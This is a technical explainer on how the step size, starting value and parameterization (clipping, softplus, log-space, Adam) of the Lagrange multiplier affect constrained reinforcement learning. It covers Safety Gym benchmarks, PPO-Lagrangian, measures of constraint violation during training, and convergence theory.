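# Step size, starting value and parameterization of the Lagrange multiplier in safe reinforcement learning

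## The Lagrange multiplier and how its tuning is judged

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At every step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in modern work it is a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task, called an episode. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and sets a limit on the average total cost per episode. The Lagrange multiplier is the weight on cost in the agent's objective. Training raises the weight while cost is above the limit and lowers it while cost is below. The programmer must choose how fast the weight changes, where it starts and how the program stores it.

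### One task and its constraint

Many of the test tasks in this field come from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robots in cluttered arenas. In PointGoal1, one of the simplest, a small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards has to reach a marked circle, which moves each time the robot arrives. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page from a later library with the same tasks, lists eight hazards on the floor and one vase that adds no cost. The reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, with a bonus on arrival, and the episode stops after 1,000 steps. The hazards are flat circles that the robot can drive through, but every step inside one adds 1 to the cost. The simulator places everything at random for each episode, so the robot cannot memorize a route, and a hazard often lies between the robot and its goal.

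With the usual cost limit of 25, the robot may spend on average 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. Write J_r(π) for the average return of a policy π, J_c(π) for its average episode cost and d for the limit. The constrained problem is then:

maximize J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The difference J_c(π) − d is the excess cost, positive when the policy breaks the limit.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and train as usual. OpenAI's release post illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is too low, reckless driving is profitable. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper behind the benchmark suite, adds that an agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too severe, and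 that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. In the constrained version, the designer picks the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

### The multiplier update and the balancing value

The adjustable fine is the multiplier λ. It enters through a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

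Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier that makes it as small as possible. While the policy exceeds the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so the multiplier rises and cost weighs more heavily in the next round of policy training. While the policy is under the limit, a smaller λ lowers L and the multiplier falls. One step of gradient descent on λ gives the basic update:

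new λ = max(0, old λ + η (J_c − d))

Here η is the multiplier step size. The max with zero is the projection, which resets the multiplier to zero whenever an update would make it negative, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost. If η is 0.01 and the robot's average cost is 60, the excess is 35 and the multiplier rises by 0.35. If the cost then drops to 20, each further update lowers the multiplier by 0.05. In PointGoal1, the excess can in principle reach 975 but cannot fall below −25, since cost cannot be negative, so the multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall.

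The update adds up excess cost over time, so *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes it as integral control, the engineering term for control that responds to accumulated error. Such a controller is prone to overshoot. The multiplier grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it may be larger than necessary by the time the cost falls to the limit.

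If λ is fixed at 0, the best possible policy ignores hazards. At larger fixed values, the best policy's cost is lower, and at some point it just meets the limit. The λ needed to reach that point is the balancing value, λ*, which is the extra return the agent could earn for each extra unit of permitted cost.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a balancing value of λ exists if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. This is not obvious, because policy training is not a convex problem, and in such problems the best penalized solution can fall short of the best constrained one. For any λ, the largest attainable value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return within the limit. The theorem states that the smallest of these upper bounds equals that best return. The proof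 uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third that visits every state and action exactly as often as the two do on average, so its return and cost lie halfway between theirs. The curve of best return against permitted cost is therefore concave, and its slope at the limit is the balancing value. For neural-network policies, a small gap remains between the smallest bound and the best return, and it shrinks as the network approximates policies better.

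The theorem does not provide a way to find the balancing value. Paternain and colleagues note that a penalty weight has no straightforward relation to the levels the trained policy ends up with. The balancing value also depends on arbitrary units. As Stooke and colleagues point out, multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the balancing value ten times larger. A step size or starting value that suits one task may therefore be far off for another, even when both have a limit of 25.

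Even knowing λ* may not be enough to find a policy that satisfies the constraint, because several policies can tie for best at that value and some of them may violate it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer places and as much of the rest as possible in the middle one, which it has to pass through to get from one side to the other. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each place solves the problem. With a weight of 1 on each outer place, every place gives the same reward and all policies tie, including one that never leaves the first outer place. With any other weights, the best policy breaks a requirement. Safety Gym tasks have one constraint and a far richer set of policies, so the example is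 better evidence of a limit in the theory than of what will happen with robots.

A more practical difficulty is that λ* applies to a fully trained policy, whereas the multiplier changes while the policy is still learning. Stooke and colleagues observe that a run started exactly at λ* can drift away from it, because each round only partly optimizes the policy.

### PPO-Lagrangian

Researchers usually train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent first collects a batch of experience. For each action in the batch, PPO estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, going over the same batch several times. To keep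 the policy from moving too far on one batch, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 percent.

PPO-Lagrangian estimates a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each action, and trains on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a public code library, shows this combination, which the code then divides by 1 + λ. It also describes updating λ once per epoch from the cost of the current episodes. An epoch here is a whole round of data collection and policy training, so the policy takes many gradient steps between updates to λ.

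The multiplier is updated only once per epoch, so it gets few updates. Ray and colleagues trained the simpler robots for 10 million environment steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 epochs, with 30 episodes per batch for estimating the average cost. If the average cost stayed 35 above the limit, plain gradient updates with a step size of 0.0001 would need 286 of those epochs to raise the multiplier from 0 to 1.

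### Final return, final cost and violation during training

A multiplier setting can look good or bad depending on the measure used. Final return is the average return of the policy at the end of training, and final cost is that policy's average episode cost, which should be at or below the limit. Neither measures what happened earlier in training. A run may end with an excellent policy after hundreds of epochs far above the limit, and a robot learning in the real world can hurt people and damage property during those epochs. Violation during training therefore needs its own measure, and researchers have used two main ones.

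Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of environment steps in the whole run. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per episode during training equaled the limit. They defend the measure by arguing that every unit of cost is an unsafe event, whether or not the episode stayed under the limit, and that a rate allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They concede that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one. High costs early in training can also have little effect on the rate if the run is long.

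Stooke and colleagues instead measure the cumulative violation, which is the sum of the positive part of the excess cost over all training iterations. With a limit of 25, an epoch at cost 60 adds 35 and an epoch at cost 10 adds nothing, so safe epochs do not offset unsafe ones. Three invented runs of 300 epochs, all with this limit, show how the two measures behave.

| Episode cost over the run | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
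|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0.025 | 0 |
| 50 and 0 in alternate epochs | 0.025 | 3,750 |
| 100 for 50 epochs, then 10 for 250 | 0.025 | 3,750 |

The cost rate does not distinguish any of these runs. Cumulative violation separates the steady run from the others, but it is the same for a run that never settles and a run that exceeds the limit only early in training. Only the cost curve shows that difference, which is central to questions about the multiplier's starting value. Cumulative violation also grows with the number of epochs, so totals from runs of different length or batch size are not comparable. Noise increases it too, because a policy exactly at the limit will measure slightly above it in about half of its epochs, and each of those adds to the total.

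Theoretical guarantees based on averages have the same problem. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual guarantees let extra safety in one episode offset a violation in another, which they do not consider safe in practice. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, add that such guarantees cover only the final policy, a mixture of those seen in training, and do not ensure safety during learning.

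The size of a reported gain also depends on the measure used. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute oscillations and frequent safety violations in existing Lagrangian methods partly to parameter sensitivity, and propose a different controller for the multiplier. They report that it reduces safety violations by up to 74 percent, the magnitude of violations by up to 89 percent and average cost by up to 67 percent.

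### The 2019 benchmark

PPO-Lagrangian is the standard baseline largely because of experiments by Ray and colleagues. They combined three robots (the simple Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two hazard densities to create 18 constrained environments. They ran each algorithm with three random seeds per environment and used a constraint limit of 25 throughout.

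To average over such different tasks, they divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost. A normalized return of 1 therefore means that the policy earned as much reward as unconstrained PPO. Normalized violation is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, divided by the same amount for unconstrained PPO. It is 0 if the policy met the limit. The comparison included TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every policy update.

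| Normalized measure | PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.0 | 0.784 | 0.24 | 1.094 | 0.331 |
| Violation | 1.0 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 1.132 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 0.646 | 0.245 | 1.004 | 0.265 |

CPO kept more than three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian, but its excess cost was still 59 percent of unconstrained PPO's. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, and by that rule the Lagrangian methods won. The result surprised them because it contradicted the paper that introduced CPO. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later traced CPO's failure to constraining an approximation of the cost. CPO kept the approximation within bounds, but the true cost exceeded the limit.

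PPO-Lagrangian lost much of its return in meeting the constraint, and it lost more in harder environments. Its normalized return was 0.354 in the environments with fewer hazards and 0.126 in the denser ones. With the four-legged robot, the return was 0.0 at a violation of 0.021, although unconstrained PPO had taught the same robot to walk. Ray and colleagues conclude that constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe locomotion. A multiplier that climbs too high too early would produce the same pattern, because a heavy penalty discourages the agent from moving. The benchmark has no runs with other multiplier settings, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

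PPO-Lagrangian remains in use. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among safe algorithms that learn without a model of their environment, and *SGPC* (November 2026) still lists PPO-Lagrangian as a typical method. Yet Ray and colleagues had tuned each class of algorithm by hand only until it performed reasonably, and they warned against reading the results as the best each class could do. That tuning included the multiplier settings in their released code. When a newer method beats PPO-Lagrangian at settings nobody has optimized for the task, some of the margin may be due to those settings.

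## What mathematical analysis says about step size and starting value

Summing the basic updates over a training run shows how much cost above the limit is needed to raise the multiplier by a given amount, for any task and any policy-training algorithm. Predicting when that excess occurs, and whether the cost settles at the limit, requires further assumptions about how the policy responds to the multiplier.

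### The accounting bound

Write e_k for the excess cost in epoch k and λ_k for the multiplier during that epoch. The projection can only raise the result of an update, so λ_{k+1} is at least λ_k + η e_k. Adding up K of these inequalities cancels every multiplier except the first and the last:

e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{K−1} ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / η

The two sides of the inequality are equal as long as the projection never acts. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) uses the inequality to prove that the long-run average cost ends up at or below the limit. The proof requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit, because this keeps the multiplier from growing in proportion to the number of epochs.

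The right-hand side can be large for a run of ordinary length. Suppose the balancing value is 1 and the multiplier starts at 0. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier reaches 1 after the cost has exceeded the limit by a total of 100, for example after four epochs at cost 50 under a limit of 25. Halving the step size doubles the total to 200. With a step size of 0.0001 the total is 10,000, which is why the climb in the earlier example took 286 epochs at 35 above the limit.

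A run that starts and ends at the balancing value has a net excess of zero at any step size. If the run starts higher, the net excess must be negative for the multiplier to come down to that value. With a start at 2, a balancing value of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the cost must fall short of the limit by 100 in total. Even an agent that incurs no cost falls short by only 25 per epoch, so the multiplier takes at least four epochs to come down. With a step size of 0.0001, it takes at least 400 epochs, more than the 333 in a Safety Gym run.

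The sum is signed, so it can hide oscillation. The earlier run that alternated between costs of 50 and 0 has a net excess of zero, although its cumulative violation is 3,750. Cumulative violation obeys a different inequality. No single update can raise the multiplier by more than η times the positive part of the excess, and therefore:

cumulative violation ≥ (highest multiplier reached − λ_0) / η

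This lower bound holds whether or not the projection acts. The update rule alone provides no upper bound, because a run could oscillate forever.

The projection also prevents early safety from offsetting later violations. If a robot hardly moves at first, its cost is below the limit and the multiplier stays at zero. When the robot later learns to drive through hazards, raising the multiplier takes as much excess cost as if the safe epochs had never happened. The total excess since the multiplier was last zero is exactly the current multiplier divided by η.

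Both inequalities refer to the measured cost, an average over a few dozen episodes that differs somewhat from the policy's true cost. They also apply only to the plain update, which moves the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost. The Adam optimizer doesn't preserve this proportion, because it rescales each step by the size of recent gradients.

### The oscillator

To predict when the excess occurs, one needs a model of how the policy reacts to the multiplier. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, supplied one for neural networks long before safe reinforcement learning adopted it. They minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0 and let both variables move continuously. With a rate α for the multiplier, which Stooke and colleagues added when they applied the model to safe reinforcement learning, the equations are:

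x' = −∇f − λ∇g

λ' = α g(x)

Here x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second into it gives:

x'' + A x' + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The spring pulls x towards the constraint, and its stiffness is proportional to α. The friction is the matrix A, the curvature of the Lagrangian, which does not contain α. A faster multiplier therefore stiffens the spring without adding friction. Platt and Barr define an energy as the sum of a kinetic part and a part that grows with the squared excess. They show that this energy keeps falling if A is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction. The system then settles on the constraint, provided that x and λ stay bounded.

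A one-dimensional example makes the behaviour concrete. Minimize ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. Read x as the policy's cost, 1 as the limit and 2 as the cost of a policy that ignores safety. At x = 1 the objective pulls x upwards with a force of 1, so the balancing value is 1. With y = x − 1 for the excess, the two equations are y' = 1 − y − λ and λ' = αy, and together they give:

y'' + y' + αy = 0

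The solutions are exponentials with rates (−1 ± √(1 − 4α))/2. The square root is real for α up to 1/4, so the excess decays without oscillating. For larger α the square root is imaginary, so the excess oscillates.

Training begins at x = 2 with λ0 = 0. For α = 0.09 the excess is 1.125e^(−0.1t) − 0.125e^(−0.9t), which declines slowly and stays positive. At the critical value of 0.25 it is (1 + t/2)e^(−t/2), which also stays positive but falls much sooner. For α = 4.25 it is e^(−t/2)(cos 2t + ¼ sin 2t). The cost crosses the limit at time 0.9, when the multiplier has reached 2.31, and the multiplier then drives x down to 0.54. The objective there is 1.06, compared with 0.5 at the solution. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding loss would be a loss of return. The multiplier stays above zero in all three cases, so the projection never acts and the accounting bound holds with equality. The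 table gives the results, and its last column covers runs that begin at the balancing value instead.

| α | Highest λ from λ0 = 0 | Net excess from λ0 = 0 | Time until x stays within 0.05 of the limit, from λ0 = 0 | Cumulative violation from λ0 = 0 | Cumulative violation from λ0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.00 | 11.1 | 31 | 11.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
| 4.25 | 2.31 | 0.24 | 5.3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

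Raising α from 0.25 to 4.25 divides the net excess by 17 but the cumulative violation only by 5, because swings below the limit offset the later swings above it only in the net excess. The oscillating run still has the least cumulative violation of the three. Oscillation is not unsafe in itself in this model, and its main drawback is the reward lost while x is below the limit. The swings fade as e^(−t/2) at every α above 1/4, so raising α further does not slow convergence here, whereas Platt and Barr observe that a stronger constraint lengthens the time to convergence.

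The starting value matters most when the multiplier is slow. At α = 0.09, starting at 1 instead of 0 removes 92 percent of the violation. At α = 4.25 it removes only a fifth, because a fast multiplier soon leaves its starting value. Even a multiplier that starts at the balancing value moves away from it. At α = 0.25 it rises to 1.18 before returning, because the cost is still above the limit when training begins. If the policy instead starts at x = 0, well within the limit, the multiplier falls to 0.82 while the policy is too cautious, and the cost then exceeds the limit by the same total of 0.74. Stooke and colleagues' remark that even a lucky start can drift therefore holds in the simplest possible case.

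The critical value of 1/4 depends on the units of cost and on how fast the policy changes. If x moves s times as fast for the same gradient, the equation becomes y'' + sy' + sαy = 0, and oscillation begins above α = s/4. Slower policy training therefore lowers the multiplier rate at which oscillation begins. Measuring cost in units one-tenth the size has the same effect on the oscillation as multiplying α by 100, because both the excess that drives the multiplier and the policy's response to each unit of λ become ten times larger.

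### Noise, delay and missing friction

Real training differs from the example in ways that mostly disadvantage a fast multiplier. The first difference is that cost measurements are noisy. If their errors are independent and random, with variance σ² per unit of time, the same equations give the true cost a long-run variance of ασ²/2 around the limit. A rate of 4.25 therefore produces 17 times as much variance as a rate of 0.25, and the cumulative violation from these fluctuations grows for as long as training lasts.

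Delay is more dangerous. Without it, the example eventually settles for every value of α. If the multiplier reacts to the cost from one time unit earlier, any α above about 1.13 makes the swings grow until the projection stops them. A related hazard is *parametric resonance*, in which slow periodic changes in the environment amplify the oscillation. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes a source of delay in three reference implementations of Lagrangian methods. The policy trains on a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, while the multiplier uses the raw cost of recent episodes. When the environment changes, the raw cost reflects the change at once, but the critic lags behind.

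Damping comes from curvature, which the example has plenty of but other problems may lack. When Platt and Barr tried a problem with a linear objective, decoding a noisy signal into a grid of on and off values, the basic method oscillated without any damping. Adding a penalty on the squared constraint fixed this, and strengths anywhere from 0.02 to 2 worked. Stooke and colleagues get a similar effect from a multiplier term proportional to the current excess cost. Constrained reinforcement learning resembles the decoding problem because return and cost are both linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. In those terms, a constrained reinforcement learning problem has no curvature of its own, so any damping has to come from the network, the training algorithm or an extra term in the objective.

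### Convergence with a slow multiplier

The older convergence theory avoids oscillation by making the multiplier ever slower relative to the policy. Vivek Borkar gave an algorithm of this type for constrained decision problems in 2005, and Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the approach to neural-network policies. Let η_k be the multiplier's step size at update k and β_k the policy's. The conditions are:

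Σ η_k = Σ β_k = ∞

Σ (η_k² + β_k²) < ∞

η_k / β_k → 0

Because the the step sizes have infinite sums, the policy and the multiplier can move as far as they need to from any starting value. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random errors to average out. The last condition makes the multiplier's step shrink faster than the policy's. Steps of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all three conditions, and after 333 updates the multiplier's step is about a tenth of the policy's.

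In the proof, the multiplier is almost constant on the policy's timescale, so the policy follows ordinary gradient ascent on a fixed objective and approaches a local optimum for the current λ. On the multiplier's timescale, the policy has already reached that optimum, so the multiplier's updates depend only on λ, through the cost of the optimized policy. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the pair converges with probability 1 to a fixed point, assuming bounded noise and stable iterates. To show that the fixed point satisfies the cost limit, they also assume that every local minimum of the cost satisfies it. If that assumption fails, training can converge to a policy that exceeds the limit.

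The convergence conditions concern an infinite run. They still hold if every step size for the multiplier is made 1,000 times larger, or if the first million are changed in any way. The theorem permits any starting value within the allowed range and puts no bound on the violation before convergence. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier implies many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. Shrinking steps make this worse. With a constant excess of 35, a multiplier that starts at zero passes 3 after nine epochs if the step size is fixed at 0.01, but needs about 3,000 epochs if the step size is 0.01/k at epoch k.

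The starting value can still affect the final policy because the theorem only covers local solutions. Tessler and colleagues argue that an agent with a large penalty early in training may attend only to the constraint and quickly get stuck in a poor local optimum. They are arguing against large fixed penalties, but the same reasoning applies to a high λ0 that decreases slowly. The oscillator cannot show this effect because its objective has a single optimum.

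Tessler and colleagues did not follow the schedule in their own experiments. For simulated robots with a limit on motor torque, they started the multiplier at 0 with a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a decay factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which they chose to avoid oscillation. Applying that factor a million times shrinks the step by only 0.1 percent. Geometric decay violates the first condition because the steps add up to a finite total, but that total is too large to matter in practice. For a rover crossing a grid of rocks, they used a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and a starting value of 0.6, neither of which can be derived from the theory. They chose the starting value to shorten the initial phase of training.

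### Tying the policy's learning rate to the multiplier

Chen and colleagues keep the multiplier's step constant and adjust the policy's. Their analysis concerns the smallest upper bound on return that the multipliers visited in training provide, and how far it is from the true minimum. With G as the largest possible size of the excess, the gap after K updates is at most:

(λ_0 − λ*)² / (2ηK) + ηG²/2 + average policy error

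The policy error is the amount by which each round of policy training falls short of the optimum for the current multiplier. The first term grows as η gets smaller, while the second term shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = |λ_0 − λ*| / (G√K). For example, if λ_0 is 1 away from λ*, the excess is at most G = 35, and there are K = 333 updates, this step size is about 0.0016. Halving the distance between λ_0 and λ* halves the step size. This is the most explicit link between starting value and step size in this literature, but it requires knowing λ*, and it doesn't limit the cost of any one policy or the violation during training.

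The adaptive method targets the policy error. The faster the gradient changes, the shorter a gradient step must be to remain reliable. L_R and L_C measure this rate of change for return and cost. The rate for the whole objective is L(λ) = L_R + λL_C, so a larger multiplier calls for shorter policy steps. Chen and colleagues derive two learning rates, 1/(2L(λ)) and μ/(2L(λ)²), by minimizing two different bounds on the error. Here μ measures how strongly the objective curves. Both derivations assume that the objective is strongly convex in the policy's parameters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption generally fails in reinforcement learning but suggest that it may hold near a local optimum.

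The constants are hard to estimate, so the practical version sets the policy learning rate to H₁/(λ + H₂) (the linear rule) or H₁/(λ + H₂)², with H₁ and H₂ chosen by hand. The linear rule uses H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, which gives a learning rate of 0.00033 at λ = 0 and 0.000125 at λ = 5. The practical version also replaces the plain multiplier update with one based on the current excess over the constraint limit and its rate of change, so the experiments do not test the update that the theorem covers.

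A preliminary test supports the premise. Chen and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier λ on a task where a simulated car earns reward for driving but must respect a speed limit and a boundary. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 did better than 0.0003 at λ = 1 but worse at λ = 5. They then compared the adaptive rules with four constant rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 on four tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and five runs each. The adaptive rules beat every constant rate on the two tasks that reward driving in a circle, and roughly matched the best constant rate on the other two.

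The benefit looks more modest in a sensitivity test on the car task, where Chen and colleagues scaled each rule's learning rate by factors from 0.2 to 4. The constant rate had an average return of 514 at an average cost of 9.0, the linear rule 529 at 11.0, which is over the limit, and the quadratic rule 531 at 9.9. Much of the gap in return comes from the smallest setting, where the constant rate earned only 421. Without that setting, the average returns are 527, 533 and 534. Their code also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ, which already keeps its gradient from growing with the multiplier and removes much of the theoretical reason for the adaptive rate. The method makes results somewhat less sensitive to the policy learning rate, but the experiments did not vary the multiplier's step size or starting value.

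### Constant steps and the final policy

One question in recent theory is whether the last policy of a run converges when both step sizes stay constant. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) begins with the case in which one variable maximizes and the other minimizes their product. Each pair of simultaneous gradient steps multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), where a is the step size. That factor exceeds 1 for every step size, so the iterates always spiral outwards, though more slowly when the step is smaller. At a step size of 0.6, the distance grows by 17 percent per update.

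They also construct a problem with two actions, where the policy may choose the more rewarding one at most 30 percent of the time. A mild penalty for departing from a reference policy adds some curvature. With both step sizes at 0.6, the standard method still failed to converge, but their optimistic version, which uses a prediction of the next gradient in each update, did converge. In their code, the multiplier moves in proportion to 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is the current constraint gradient. This equals g_t plus its change since the previous step, and these changes add up over time to the current gradient. For a multiplier updated directly, the correction therefore amounts to adding a term proportional to the current excess over the limit, the same remedy that Stooke and colleagues reached through control theory.

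Li and colleagues prove that, for suitable step sizes, each update shrinks the distance to the solution by a constant factor. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, and that the reference policy gives every action some probability. For neural networks, they guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

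The plain multiplier update can also converge with constant steps if the objective has enough added curvature. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus for randomness in the policy and a small pull of the multiplier towards zero. Both additions shift the solution, so they must shrink with the error ε that the user will accept in return and constraint. For problems small enough for a table of states and actions, with exact gradients and λ0 = 0, the requirements are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

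| Policy training between multiplier updates | Multiplier step size | Total policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly to the optimum | ε | 1/ε² |
| One update | ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |
| One update, after first training nearly to the optimum at λ0 | ε^2.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |

With one policy update at a time, halving the error requires a multiplier step 16 times smaller and 32 times as many updates. The step must be small so that the target the policy is tracking doesn't move far between updates. The rate of 1/ε^3.5 also holds for larger problems in which the policy scores actions by a weighted sum of given features, if the features are expressive enough. On a two-action test problem, Lu and colleagues' method converged while a standard one kept oscillating.

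By the accounting bound, raising the multiplier from 0 to its balancing value λ* takes a cumulative violation during training of at least λ* divided by the step size, and the pull towards zero can only increase that amount. With the step sizes above, halving the final error multiplies this minimum by 16 in the one-update case and by about 6 if the policy is prepared first. With λ0 = 0, however, that preparation trains a policy that ignores cost. Starting near λ* would avoid much of this violation but barely change the proven convergence rate, because the effect of the starting distance fades exponentially with the number of updates.

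The opposite extreme from tiny steps is a multiplier that jumps straight to its best value for the current policy. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this value is always 0 when cost is below the limit and the largest permitted multiplier when cost is above it. Their method smooths the jump with a quadratic penalty on λ and a term that weights recent episodes by their return and cost. They prove that it converges on small tabular problems, even when the multiplier reacts to the previous policy, if a quantity q is below 1. This quantity is how far the best policy moves per unit of λ, multiplied by how far λ moves per unit of change in the policy. Weakening the quadratic penalty lowers their bound on the final constraint violation but raises q in the same proportion. A multiplier responsive enough to hold cost close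 to the limit may therefore fall outside the range covered by their convergence proof.

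## How softplus, log-space and Adam change a multiplier step

Much working code departs from the basic update. It may store another number and compute the multiplier from that, or pass the gradient to an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales it. The settings file still lists a single learning rate. When the cost is 25 above the limit, a learning rate of 0.01 can raise the multiplier by 0.25 per epoch in one program and by 0.00000025 in another.

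### The effective step

Suppose the code stores a number z and computes the multiplier as λ = φ(z), where φ is the parameterization. Write e for the excess cost and exp for the exponential function. The update tries to increase λe, whose slope with respect to z is φ'(z)e by the chain rule. A plain gradient step is therefore:

new z = z + η φ'(z) e

The agent's objective contains λ rather than z, and a small change in z changes λ by φ'(z) times as much. This gives:

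change in λ ≈ φ'(z)² η e

The parameterization multiplies the nominal step by the square of the slope, because the slope enters once through the gradient and again through the conversion back to λ.

With a clipped multiplier, z is λ itself, so the slope and the factor are both 1. The softplus function, φ(z) = ln(1 + exp(z)), is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Its slope is exp(z)/(1 + exp(z)), which equals 1 − exp(−λ) because exp(λ) = 1 + exp(z), so the factor is (1 − exp(−λ))². In log-space, the code stores the logarithm of the multiplier, so φ(z) = exp(z), the slope is λ, and the factor is λ².

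| λ | Clipped | Softplus | Log-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 25 |

Softplus behaves like log-space when the multiplier is small and like clipping when it is large. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) derives the same contrast for the constants that limit how sharply a neural network responds to its input. With an exponential, increasing the stored number by 1 always increases the logarithm of the resulting value by 1. With softplus, the increase is close to 1 when the value is small and shrinks as the value grows, to about 0.2 at a value of 5.

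The factor at the balancing value determines how the multiplier behaves late in training. In the oscillator, this factor multiplies the rate α. A log-space multiplier with a balancing value of 5 therefore moves 25 times as fast as a clipped one with the same setting, and may oscillate where the clipped one would not. With a balancing value of 0.1, it moves one hundredth as fast. Because the balancing value depends on the units of reward, rescaling the rewards can change a log-space multiplier from faster than the clipped one to slower, or the reverse.

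The formula for the change in λ holds only for small steps, and log-space steps do not stay small. With a step size of 0.01 and a constant excess of 25, a clipped multiplier that starts at 1 reaches 2.5 after six updates. A log-space multiplier that also starts at 1 goes to 1.28, 1.77, 2.76, 5.5, 21.6 and then about 4,800, because each increase in λ enlarges the next gradient.

### Clipping and upper caps

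Clipping, another name for the projection in the basic update, is the simplest method. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) describes gradient updates with this projection as a dominant method in constrained deep learning, with negligible overhead. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties, multipliers typically start at zero. Starting there is harmless with clipping because the slope at zero is 1, so the first epoch above the limit raises the multiplier by the full ηe.

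The reset must act on the stored number, z. If the program instead let z go negative and computed λ as max(0, z), the ReLU function, the slope would be zero for every negative z, and gradient updates could never bring the multiplier back. *Zero Collapse* (2026) documents this failure in the outputs of policy networks. At the learning rates it highlights, policies with softplus outputs kept a high reward in all three runs, while ReLU policies that were otherwise matched collapsed or stayed at a low reward. At smaller learning rates, some of the softplus policies made little progress before training ended. The paper concludes that changing the function also changes the effective learning scale.

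Some programs also cap the multiplier. The *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation for OmniSafe, a public library of safe reinforcement learning methods, lists an optional upper bound that is off by default. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, the update discards any further excess cost, just as the projection at zero discards unused safety. The multiplier then has less far to fall after a long violation. But if the cap is below the balancing value, the penalty can never become large enough to bring the cost down to the limit. The analysis in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) keeps each multiplier between 0 and a cap, and assumes that the cap exceeds the largest optimal multiplier. That assumption is hard to check before training because nobody knows the balancing value yet.

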